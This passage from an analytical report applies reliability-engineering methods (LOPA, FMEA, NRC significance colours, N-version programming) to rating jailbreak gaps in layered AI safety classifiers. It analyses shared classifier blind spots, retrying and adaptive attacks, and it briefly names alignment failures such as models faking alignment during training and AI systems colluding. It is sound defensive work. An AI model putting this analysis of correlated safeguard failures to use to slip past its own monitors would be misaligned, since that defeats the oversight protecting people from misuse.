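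Still, the tenfold minimum is arbitrary. A classifier that stops 45 requests gets credit for a tenfold reduction and one that stops 44 gets none, although it lets only one more harmful request through. Teams that work in powers of ten have some reason to accept this, since a factor of 2.5 is closer to 1 than to 10 on a logarithmic scale. A developer with exact test results would find it harder to justify ignoring them.

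An alarm and evacuation plan might save only some of the people near a fuel tank. The UK guidance says such a plan isn't effective enough to be a layer for the whole population, but the team should consider it when estimating the consequences. A developer could similarly account for a partly effective safeguard by basing its estimate of harm on 20 successful requests instead of 50. This would lower the estimate if each answer enabled a separate attack, but not if the attacker needed only one answer.

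If an attacker needs only a single answer, the monitor fails the requirement to act in time. For an attack that takes weeks, monitoring and account closure could together form a complete layer, but the developer would first have to test how often they stop such attacks, which it hasn't done in the example.

### Multiplying ranks instead of probabilities

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method that is superficially similar. Engineers list the ways each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In a common version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect before it does damage. They then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

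FMEA's list of failure modes is useful, and the UK fuel-storage guidance suggests FMEA as one way to check whether layers are independent. Multiplying the scores is the weak part of the method, because the scores are ordinal. Like CVSS scores, they rank failures but don't measure how far apart they are.

Suppose a catastrophic gap scores 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, while a nuisance scores 3, 6 and 4. Multiplying the scores gives 60 for the catastrophic gap and 72 for the nuisance, so the nuisance ranks first. If the engineers had numbered the top severity category 15 instead of 10, the catastrophic gap would get 90 and rank first, although neither gap would have changed.

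An output classifier would probably lower the detection score. If the score fell from 8 to 4, the risk priority number would halve, whether the classifier stopped half of the requests or nearly all of them. LOPA avoids this problem by multiplying probabilities, so halving one of them halves the result.

### Colouring a finding by the risk it adds

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its inspection findings a colour, which for many findings depends on how much they increase the risk of a serious accident. NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), which took effect in May, sets the thresholds for increases in two measures of that risk. Core damage frequency is how often analysts expect damage to the reactor core, and large early release frequency is how often they expect a large release of radioactive material early in an accident.

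| Colour | Significance | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | Up to 1 in 1 million | Up to 1 in 10 million |
| White | Low | Above that, up to 1 in 100,000 | Above that, up to 1 in 1 million |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above that, up to 1 in 10,000 | Above that, up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Red | High | Above 1 in 10,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 |

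The thresholds for a release are ten times stricter because a release means that the later barriers failed too. The risk model already includes everything else that protects the plant, so nobody has to decide separately how much credit the backups deserve. A broken pump adds little risk if it has three good backups and a lot if it has none.

The rating also depends on how long the fault lasts. Suppose a reactor normally has a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, and a faulty pump raises it to 1 in 10,000. If the fault lasts all year, the increase is 9 in 100,000 and the finding is Yellow. If it lasts a tenth of the year, the increase averaged over the year is 9 in a million and the finding is White.

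NRC assigns a colour to the operator's deficient performance rather than to the broken part. If a pump fails because of a bad maintenance procedure, the finding is about the procedure. NRC gives no colour to a dangerous fault that doesn't come from deficient performance, though it may deal with the fault through other processes. This would be a strange rule for jailbreaks, since a gap that no developer could have foreseen is just as useful to an attacker as one they could have foreseen.

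Guidance from NRC (2000) also separates the risk of an actual event from the risk of a finding, a distinction that is more useful for AI. For an event, analysts estimate the probability that the core could have been damaged at that moment, under the known conditions. For a finding, they estimate the added risk over all the initiating events that might have occurred. Much of the dispute over Amazon's jailbreak in June was about what one demonstration had produced. Under NRC's approach, the rating would also depend on what else the same gap might let through.

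An operator must still fix the problem behind a Green finding, because NRC requires full compliance with its rules. A broken barrier can therefore be rated as low significance and still require repair.

#### Colouring the invented gap

In the developer's test, all 20 requests that get past both classifiers fall within the reported gap. Closing the gap would reduce the number of harmful answers to zero, so the gap accounts for all of the measured risk.

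Turning this into a colour requires two more numbers. The first is how many harmful requests attackers send each year. If they send 10,000, in the same mix as the test, the gap results in 200 harmful answers a year, or 500 without the output classifier. The second is the chance that a harmful answer leads to a disaster as bad as core damage, which nobody knows.

| Chance of disaster per harmful answer | With the output classifier | Without the output classifier |
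|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Yellow (2 in 100,000 per year) | Yellow (5 in 100,000 per year) |
| 1 in 100 million | White (2 in 1 million per year) | White (5 in 1 million per year) |
| 1 in 1 billion | Green (2 in 10 million per year) | Green (5 in 10 million per year) |

The output classifier doesn't change the colour in any of these rows. With other assumptions it could move a finding across a boundary, but its 2.5-fold reduction is less than half of a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale. The assumption about disasters affects the colour far more than the classifier does.

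### How important each barrier looks

Reliability engineers also measure how much a whole system depends on each of its parts. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which total risk would rise if a part stopped working completely:

Risk achievement worth = risk without the part ÷ present risk

With both invented classifiers in place, 20 of the 1,000 harmful requests get through. Without the input classifier, the 50 that the output classifier misses would get through. The input classifier's risk achievement worth is therefore 50 ÷ 20, or 2.5. The output classifier has the same value, because the input classifier also misses 50 by itself.

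If the classifiers failed independently, only 2.5 requests would get past both. Losing either one would raise this to 50, so each would have a risk achievement worth of 20.

The following table keeps each classifier's own misses at 50 and changes only how many of them the two have in common.

| Requests that both miss, per 1,000 | Conditional miss rate | Worth of each classifier | Worth of the pair |
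|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (independent) | 5% | 20 | 400 |
| 10 | 20% | 5 | 100 |
| 20 (the invented system) | 40% | 2.5 | 50 |
| 50 (complete overlap) | 100% | 1 | 20 |

As the classifiers share more failures, more harmful requests get through, yet each classifier looks less important. If they fail on exactly the same test requests, a developer could switch either one off without letting any more of those requests through, so each has a risk achievement worth of 1. An executive could fairly conclude that either classifier hardly matters as long as the other keeps working, but would be wrong to conclude the same about the gap, because the value is low as a result of both classifiers having that gap.

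Calculating the figure for both classifiers together shows how much the protection depends on their not failing at the same time. If both failed, all 1,000 requests would reach a model that answers them, fifty times as many as now.

Another useful measure is how much risk would disappear if the developer repaired the gap. Engineers measure this separately because the damage from losing a part can be very different from the benefit of improving it. In the invented system, losing the whole input classifier would multiply the risk by 2.5 (its risk achievement worth), while closing its one reported gap would remove all of the measured risk. The benefit of repair is more relevant for rating a gap, while risk achievement worth is better suited to deciding which classifiers the developer most needs to keep working.

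### Random faults and deliberate attacks

The main objection to borrowing any of these methods is that engineers designed them for random faults with known failure rates, whereas jailbreaks come from people trying to make safeguards fail. The IAEA says that INES is not for security-related events or malicious acts.

A relief valve's failure rate of once in 100 demands doesn't depend on anyone's intent, but the output classifier's miss rate depends on which requests an attacker chooses. The rate is 40% for someone who picks requests from the family at random, and 100% for someone who already knows one of the 20 that work. The frequency of attacks is also unstable, because it may jump on the day someone publishes a jailbreak.

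Failure rates for AI safeguards are also based on shorter records. In Frederickson's example, the site had removed and tested its relief valve every year for 15 years without finding a blockage. Bridges and colleagues warn that even 20 years of records from one site may be too few to establish a failure rate. A developer may replace a classifier within weeks, as Anthropic did in June, and records for the old version are of little use for estimating the new one's failure rate.

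Developers have one advantage over chemical plants in that they can run thousands of test requests in an afternoon. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses fewer than 10% of the requests in a gap, a developer would need to test 29 random requests from that gap and find no misses. Showing a miss rate below 1%, about what the IAEA expects of a layer, would take 299 requests with no misses. These numbers apply only if the test requests resemble the ones attackers will send, which is much harder to establish.

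Developers can also collect better records of near misses. Bridges and colleagues define a near miss as an event that tests the last one or two layers, or the discovery of a layer in a failed state. They think companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for every loss, but companies actually report about two. In an AI system, every harmful request that the input classifier lets through and the output classifier blocks is a near miss, and the developer can log all of them automatically.

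One way security analysts deal with opponents is to assume an attack is under way instead of estimating how often attacks will happen. They then estimate only how likely the attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do. The INES table for shut-down reactors and fuel plants works much like this, because it uses the worst consequences and the remaining layers of protection and has no column for frequency. Leaving out how likely the gap is to be exploited also makes the result closer to a severity rating. But analysts can then no longer use thresholds like the NRC's, which are frequencies.

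Another approach is to define the attacker. Planners who protect nuclear plants define the attackers that guards must be able to defeat, including how many there are and what weapons they carry, and test the guards in mock attacks. A developer could define an attacker by skill, budget and number of attempts, then measure how often skilled testers within those limits get past the remaining safeguards. This success rate would replace the probability of failure on demand. FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of jailbreaking a model are already close to such a measure for complete products. The rating would depend on how the attacker is defined, and assuming a weak attacker would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

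Analysts can also rate findings without some of the numbers. NRC uses the same four colours for security findings as for safety findings, and it defines each colour in words as well as frequencies. White means that safety margins have shrunk only minimally, while Red may mean an unacceptable loss of margin. NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019) supports an alternative method for findings that are difficult to estimate with quantitative tools. Inspectors using this method consider whether a finding has weakened defence in depth or reduced safety margins. An AI developer could use a similar procedure when it doesn't know how often attackers will strike. This would leave more room for judgement, and so for disagreement of the kind that made Fable 5's rating contentious.

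LOPA makes some allowance for people who interfere with safeguards. AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* lists seven core attributes of a layer, including access security, which means keeping unauthorised people from changing or disabling the layer. A jailbreak usually leaves the classifier unchanged and finds something it doesn't recognise, so access security is only a small part of the defence against jailbreaks.

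None of these replies makes a failure rate from random tests reliable against an opponent. However, the objection is stronger against giving a safeguard credit than against refusing it. An attacker who writes requests in the style of the reported gap and picks among them at random already gets past the output classifier 40% of the time, and one who knows more will do at least as well. So if a safeguard fails too often on random requests to qualify under LOPA, a developer can be fairly confident that it doesn't deserve credit against a deliberate attacker either.

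Passing the test proves much less. If the output classifier stopped 49 of the 50 requests, it would qualify for a fiftyfold reduction, but an attacker who had the remaining request would still get the answer.

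## Whether the other safeguards fail on the same requests

A second safeguard adds protection only on the requests that the first one misses. If two classifiers each block 95% of harmful requests but miss the same 5%, the pair blocks no more than either does alone. Chemical engineers don't count a safety layer as extra protection if it might fail together with another, and bounty programs avoid the problem by paying only for requests that get past every safeguard. Anyone who wants to lower a gap's severity rating partway because of other safeguards has to know how much the safeguards' failures overlap.

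### Why overall coverage misleads

The developer of the invented system ran both classifiers on all 1,000 harmful requests, so it can count every combination of results:

| | Output classifier blocks | Output classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier blocks | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Input classifier misses | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

A joint miss is a request that gets past both classifiers. The joint miss rate follows from two other rates:

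Joint miss rate = input classifier's miss rate × output classifier's conditional miss rate

The output classifier misses 40% of the requests that the other classifier misses. Since the other classifier misses 5% of all requests, both miss 5% × 40%, or 20 per 1,000, which matches the test result. If the classifiers failed independently, the output classifier would miss only 5% of those requests, its overall rate, and both would miss 2.5 per 1,000.

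The mistake matters most when deciding whether to repair the gap. The repair would prevent 20 harmful answers per 1,000 requests, but a manager who relied on the overall rate would expect it to prevent only 2.5.

The overall rate is misleading because it mostly reflects requests that the input classifier already blocks. The output classifier misses only 30 of those 950 requests (3.2%). That low miss rate would be valuable if the input classifier stopped working altogether, but it doesn't make the reported gap less severe.

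A conditional miss rate can also depend on which safeguard has already failed. Both classifiers have a rate of 40% here only because each misses 50 requests in total. If the output classifier missed 200, including the same 20, its conditional miss rate would still be 40%, or 20 of the 50 requests that the input classifier misses. The input classifier's rate would fall to 10%, or 20 of the 200 that the output classifier misses. A developer that publishes a single figure should therefore state which safeguard it assumes has failed.

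Agreement rates and correlations can hide how much the classifiers' misses overlap. The two classifiers give the same verdict on 94% of the requests, compared with 90.5% for independent classifiers with the same miss rates. The correlation between their misses is 0.37, which sounds moderate. A reader would not guess from either figure that eight times as many harmful requests get past both classifiers as would if their misses were independent.

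### Why separately built safeguards fail together

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, a method dating from 1978. Several teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. This was expensive because *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again.

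The method relies on separate teams making different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why teams often make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. Their model gives each input *x* a number θ(*x*), the proportion of possible programmers whose version would fail on that input. Applied to safeguards, θ(*x*) is the share of possible classifiers that would miss a particular harmful request, so it measures how hard the request is to catch.

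Suppose a developer picks two classifiers at random from this population. On any one request, the chance that both miss is θ × θ. Averaging over all requests gives:

Joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the rate at which both classifiers would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between requests. It is zero if every request is equally difficult and positive otherwise. So if some requests are harder to catch than others, two separately built classifiers will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

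The invented system's totals fit a very simple version of this model. Suppose 125 of the 1,000 requests are hard, 40% of possible classifiers miss each hard request, and no classifier misses any other request. The average classifier then misses 50 requests (125 × 0.4), and the average pair jointly misses 20 (125 × 0.4 × 0.4). Adding a third classifier would reduce the joint misses to 8. If the classifiers' misses were independent, all three would miss the same request once in 8,000 requests.

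In this version, each new classifier stops 60% of the requests that reach it. If some hard requests were harder than others, later classifiers would stop a smaller share than earlier ones, because the requests that reached them would be the hardest. A developer that keeps adding similar classifiers should therefore expect each one to stop no larger a share than the one before it.

Eckhardt and Lee studied majority votes, where adding versions of a program can increase failures if most of them get the same input wrong. But when any one classifier can block a request, adding another won't let more harmful requests through, though it may add false alarms.

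#### Making safeguards differ on purpose

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the teams have a free hand, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to use different methods. Each method, A and B, then has its own difficulty for every request:

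Joint miss rate = (average of θ for A × average of θ for B) + covariance of the two

The covariance is positive if the same requests tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if requests that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair then does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

The table below keeps 125 hard requests for each method and changes only how many are hard for both.

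| Requests hard for both methods | Joint misses per 1,000 | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 125 | 20 | 40% |
| Half of them | 10 | 20% |
| About 16 (what chance would produce) | 2.5 | 5% |
| None | 0 | 0% |

Every classifier in the table misses 5% of requests overall, so a developer could go from the top row to the bottom one without lowering either classifier's overall miss rate.

Littlewood and Miller also found an optimal way to distribute different methods among the versions in certain systems that need only one working version. They found no comparably simple rule for two-out-of-three votes. Classifiers that can each block a request alone form the first kind of system, which is easier to analyze.

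#### Shared causes outside the requests

Hardware engineers often use a simpler approach, the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a shared cause that disables both components at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. For two classifiers that each miss 5% of requests:

Joint miss rate = 0.05β + (0.05 × (1 − β))²

Setting this equal to the measured 2% gives a β of about 0.38. In this model, the shared cause produces about 19 of the 20 joint misses, and the other one is a coincidence.

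The model can help predict what an improvement would achieve. If the developer halved both classifiers' miss rates to 2.5% and the classifiers failed independently, joint misses would fall to a quarter of their previous number. If β stayed at 0.38, joint misses would only halve, from 20 to about 10, because the probability of a shared failure is counted once, however many safeguards that failure disables.

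However, β only summarizes a past test. It may change after the developer retrains a classifier, and a value from one pair of safeguards may not apply to another. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe failures whose overlap changes from one input to the next.

The beta-factor model better fits failures that don't depend on what the user asks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, for example, a setting meant only for internal use disabled classifiers on the platforms where Anthropic's contractors gave feedback on its models. The setting also disabled the logging of suspicious traffic, so reviewers had no flagged conversations to examine. It stayed on from May 2025 until April 2026. Outside vendors, many with weak screening, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access. A later review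 found no clearly concerning misuse.

On those platforms, the review process missed every request that the classifiers missed, even the easiest ones, so the conditional miss rate was 100%. A test like the one in the invented example wouldn't have revealed this unless the developer had sent the requests through the contractors' platforms. A developer therefore has to check the settings, servers and staff that the safeguards share, as well as measure overlap on a set of requests.

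### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each version only after it passed 200 test cases.

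They then ran all 27 versions on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, at least two versions failed together. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that there would have been about 126 such cases if the versions had failed independently. On two of the cases, eight versions failed together.

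The students' backgrounds didn't explain the overlap. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved versions from both universities, and the version written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave similar answers, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

The tenfold excess is an average over pairs that behaved very differently. Knight and Leveson published the number of shared failures for every pair with one version from each university, from which it is easy to calculate conditional failure rates:

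| Version that failed | Possible backup | Backup's overall failure rate | Backup's failure rate on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 0.09% | 100% (323 of 323) |
| 8 | 22 | 0.97% | 11% (36 of 323) |
| 6 | 22 | 0.97% | 1.3% (15 of 1,149) |
| 3 | 24 | 0.03% | 0% (0 of 2,297) |

Version 22 was the least reliable of the 27 and failed ten times as often as version 20. But version 22 would have been a much better backup for version 8, because version 20 failed every time version 8 did. A developer that chose its second safeguard by overall miss rate could likewise pick one that misses the same requests as the first.

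The faults were also a poor predictor of which versions would fail together. Four programmers made the same error in comparing angles, and it caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their versions. But it made more than one version fail on the same case only eight times. Two safeguards can similarly have the same weakness and still seldom miss the same request.

Knight and Leveson suggested that testing might leave shared faults behind, because ordinary tests could catch most of the unusual mistakes and the remaining ones would come from parts of the problem that everyone finds difficult. If the same happens with AI safeguards, the gaps that remain after a developer's own testing may overlap more than those the developer has closed.

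The experiment used one small program written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming also criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about their work. They had claimed that an analysis that assumes independence would overestimate the reliability of multiple versions, but never that multiple versions were useless.

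### Diversity in security

Security specialists have a simpler reason to doubt redundancy, since an attacker who can defeat a defence can also defeat a second copy of it. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the value of redundancy depends on the system and the threat, because even identical copies of a server or stored data can keep a service running after an attack damages some of them. They also defend using probabilities to reason about deliberate attackers. Even if an attacker knows exactly what they are doing, the system's owner doesn't know what will come next or whether it will succeed.

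Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to make defences differ. In one, separation, designers only keep the teams and equipment apart. They can reasonably hope for independence at best, and they probably won't achieve it, because both defences still face the same inputs. An AI developer that had two teams build text classifiers without consulting each other would be in this position.

Forced diversity requires the teams to use different methods, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. For example, one safeguard could read the text of a conversation while another examined the model's internal activations. The developer wouldn't need to know in advance which requests each method would miss, but it couldn't be sure how much using different methods would help.

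Tailored diversity means making one defence especially strong where designers know another is weak. In the invented system, the developer could train the output classifier on the family of requests that the input classifier misses. This could reduce the conditional miss rate from 40% to almost nothing, while the overall miss rate would fall only from 5% to about 3%. Anthropic did something similar in June, when it trained a classifier on the behaviour Amazon's researchers had reported.

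Some evidence suggests that deliberately different safeguards can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments that found this effect with different procedures for detecting software faults. They also note that multi-version programs were much more reliable on average than single versions, even though the versions shared some failures. A second safeguard that fails on some of the same requests as the first therefore deserves less credit than an independent one would, but often still deserves some.

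### How little a small test proves

Even a developer that measures the right quantity may not have enough data. The output classifier in the invented example missed 20 of the 50 requests in the gap. If those 50 are a random sample of the family, the 95% confidence interval for its conditional miss rate is about 28% to 54% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, so the classifier could stop anywhere from about 46% to 72% of such requests. The interval given earlier for the LOPA calculation is slightly wider because it comes from a more conservative method.

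Even if the output classifier had stopped all 50 requests, the developer could say with 95% confidence only that it missed less than about 6% of the family. At a 6% miss rate, about six in 100 attempts would succeed, which is more than enough for an attacker who needs one answer.

These calculations assume that the 50 requests are independent. Testers often write several variants of each idea, and a classifier may treat those variants alike. If the 50 requests were ten ideas with five variants each, and the classifier missed every variant of four ideas, the sample size would effectively be ten. The interval would then run from about 17% to 69%.

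As the input classifier improves, it takes more requests to measure the output classifier's conditional miss rate. The invented test used 1,000 requests, but only the 50 that the input classifier missed can be used to estimate that rate. If the input classifier missed 0.5% of requests instead of 5%, the developer would need 10,000 requests to find 50 misses. The developer could save effort by writing new requests similar to those the input classifier is known to miss, as long as they resembled the ones attackers would write.

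Showing that two very reliable safeguards fail independently is harder still. If each missed one request in 1,000 and their failures were independent, both would miss the same request one time in a million. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about three million harmful requests with no joint misses. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability levels life-critical software needs. They also found the non-experimental arguments for the assumption too weak.

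More data won't help if the test has the wrong mix of requests. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes each program as having a failure set, the inputs it gets wrong. How often the program fails in practice depends on how often users send those inputs. Likewise, how often two classifiers fail together depends on how often users send the requests that both miss. If people sent each of the 20 jointly missed requests twice as often as each of the other 30 in the gap, the conditional miss rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, although neither classifier had changed. An attacker who chooses requests deliberately can push the rate much higher.

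### Correlated errors between language models

Many AI safeguards are language models, so whether they fail on the same requests depends partly on whether different language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

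Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, tended to agree more on their errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A developer that replaces two weak classifiers with two strong ones may therefore get less additional protection than it would expect from their individual scores.

The 60% figure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't a conditional miss rate. Two models could both be wrong on only two questions out of thousands, give the same wrong answer each time, and have an agreement rate of 100%. The measure would be useless for classifiers that only block or allow requests, because any two that missed the same harmful request would both have allowed it and would count as agreeing.

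Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring a joint miss rate in a simulation of hiring. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. With language models, about 20% received none. Adding screeners can therefore help much less than a calculation that assumes independence would predict. But some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% includes shared correct judgements as well as shared errors.

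Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes accuracy into account. They started from an existing statistic called error consistency:

Error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. The score is 0 if they agree only as often as independent models would, and 1 if they always agree. For the invented classifiers it is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. Goel and colleagues refined the statistic to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

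They applied it to 130 models, sorted into five bands by accuracy, and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions. This is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's model, which explains why failures overlap but doesn't address why the overlap would grow as models improve.

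A similarity score by itself doesn't give a conditional miss rate either, but for two classifiers with the same miss rate the conversion from error consistency is easy:

Conditional miss rate = miss rate + error consistency × (1 − miss rate)

With a miss rate of 5% and a score of 0.37, the conditional miss rate is 40%, as before. If both classifiers improved to a 1% miss rate and the score stayed the same, the conditional miss rate would still be about 37%. Joint misses would then be 37 times as common as they would be if the classifiers failed independently, up from eight times. At the same similarity score, assuming independence therefore underestimates joint misses by a larger factor when the classifiers are better.

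Both studies mostly used questions about knowledge and reasoning, not attempts to get harmful help, so their numbers shouldn't go into a severity rating. Goel and colleagues do mention a case that involves safeguards directly. Researchers had proposed unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that the two behaved similarly. A developer that treated them as separate layers could be counting nearly the same protection twice.

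### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

Alignment techniques, which are meant to give a model good goals or at least make it behave well, raise the same issue. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together.

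Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a model that only pretends to be aligned during training, or AI systems that collude. Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using weaker models to supervise stronger ones shared almost all of their failure conditions. These three are also among the techniques that take the fewest resources to add to current training methods.

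Other techniques complemented each other. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, might not expose such a model, but it avoids several of debate's weaknesses, including collusion between the debaters. The only condition that clearly threatened both was a model generalising dangerously from its training. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often choose a technique that fails in different ways from existing ones over a more reliable technique that fails in the same ways.

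Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical and contains no failure rates, so it can't provide a conditional miss rate. It also focuses more on misaligned models than on users with jailbreaks. The angle error in Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that knowing two protections share a weakness isn't enough to tell how often they will fail together. Lists like Dung and Mai's are more useful for deciding which pairs of safeguards to test first.

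### Combining probes with classifiers

The most direct public evidence about AI safeguards comes from the Constitutional Classifiers++ paper that Anthropic published in January 2026. The paper describes a weakness in the company's previous system, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Testers found ways to make the input and the output each look harmless by itself. The two classifiers were different models with different tasks, but neither had access to the whole exchange.

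Anthropic replaced both classifiers with a single one that reads the output together with the input. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, a rate less than half as high. These counts are small, and if the systems were equally robust and the queries independent, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the new system about a quarter of the time. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that two classifiers must be safer than one.

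Anthropic then tested which safeguards work best together, using about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two were external classifiers, which are separate language models that read the conversation. The third was a probe, which makes a simple calculation from the activations of the model it protects. Anthropic set all three to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so that none could look better just by blocking more.

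Combining the two external classifiers helped a little. Combining the probe with the larger external classifier helped much more and produced the lowest attack success rate of any combination, although the probe takes almost no compute to run. The probe's scores were also less correlated with that classifier's than the two external classifiers' scores were with each other. All three had similar training data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs, and the result is good evidence for forced diversity.

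But Anthropic's main results don't include a conditional miss rate. They include a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two safeguards rank the exchanges from least to most suspicious. Two safeguards could rank most exchanges differently and still both give very low scores to the same dangerous family.

The attack success rate of a combination isn't a joint miss rate either, because Anthropic averaged the safeguards' scores instead of letting each one block separately. If the probe scores an exchange as fairly suspicious but the classifier scores it as very likely harmless, the average may be too low to block it, even if the probe alone would have. Conversely, two moderate scores can together be enough for a block. Anthropic also chose the weights that worked best on the test data, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are, although equal weights did nearly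 as well for the best pair.

In the production system, the external classifier has fewer chances to help because it scores only the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes on. Suppose the invented system worked as a simple cascade, in which the output classifier examined only what the input classifier had flagged and then made the final decision. A harmful request would get through if either classifier missed it, so 80 of the 1,000 requests would get through (50 + 50 − 20), compared with 20 when each classifier can block by itself.

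In such a cascade, shared failures would reduce the total number of misses, because a request that both classifiers miss counts only once. Developers counter the extra misses by making the first stage much more sensitive, since a false alarm there uses only some computing time. Anthropic's production system did well in testing, with one serious vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts. But that result is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of a gap in the probe the classifier would cover.

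### What self-assessment adds

Offline monitoring may also catch what other safeguards miss. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that the self-assessment method used at Anthropic, in which a model briefly reviews its own conversation, had found misuse that the company's other methods had missed, so its failures don't completely overlap with theirs. This is encouraging, because the model reviewing the conversation is the same one that decided to answer, and one might expect it to repeat its mistakes.

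The main result for self-assessment is that it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful. This figure doesn't measure how often self-assessment catches what the classifier misses, because it includes only conversations the classifier caught. Suppose 1,000 conversations were harmful and the classifier caught 900. Self-assessment would flag 702 of those. It might flag 90 of the 100 that the classifier missed, or only one, and the published figure would be 78% in both cases.

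Finding some additional misuse shows that the conditional miss rate is below 100%, but a more precise estimate would require people to look for harm in conversations that the stronger classifier passed. Nearly all of these would be harmless. If one in 10,000 were harmful, reviewers would have to read about 500,000 conversations to find 50 harmful ones, which is no more evidence than the developer of the invented system has about its gap.

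## Whether an attacker can retry or adapt

Coverage describes what happens to one request, but an attacker whose request fails can send another. If the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, then:

Chance of at least one harmful answer in *n* tries = 1 − coverage*ⁿ*

In the invented system, the output classifier covers 60% of the gap in the input classifier. An attacker who sticks to the affected family of requests gets a harmful answer within three tries 78% of the time and within five tries 92% of the time.

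| Coverage | Success within 3 tries | Success within 5 tries | Tries for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (the invented system) | 78% | 92% | 5 |
| 90% | 27% | 41% | 22 |
| 95% | 14% | 23% | 45 |
| 99% | 3% | 5% | 230 |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 2,302 |

Once coverage is high, cutting misses by 90% means an attacker needs about ten times as many requests to get one through. That helps only if the extra requests are a burden to the attacker. Someone could type 45 requests in an hour or two, and a script could send 2,302 overnight.

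### Tries that aren't independent

Retrying can be much less effective than the table suggests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats the chance of success as unknown and lets it vary between requests. In the extreme case, 40% of requests always work and the other 60% never do, so repeating a failed request does not help.

A less extreme assumption is that most requests work either nearly always or nearly never. If their chances of success follow a beta distribution with parameters that add up to 1, an attacker facing 60% coverage succeeds within five tries 66% of the time instead of 92%. At 95% coverage, the chance of success within 45 tries is 20% instead of 90%. These lower chances apply only to an attacker who needs one particular answer. An attacker who would accept any answer from the family can switch to a different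 request after each block, which brings the chances back to those in the table.

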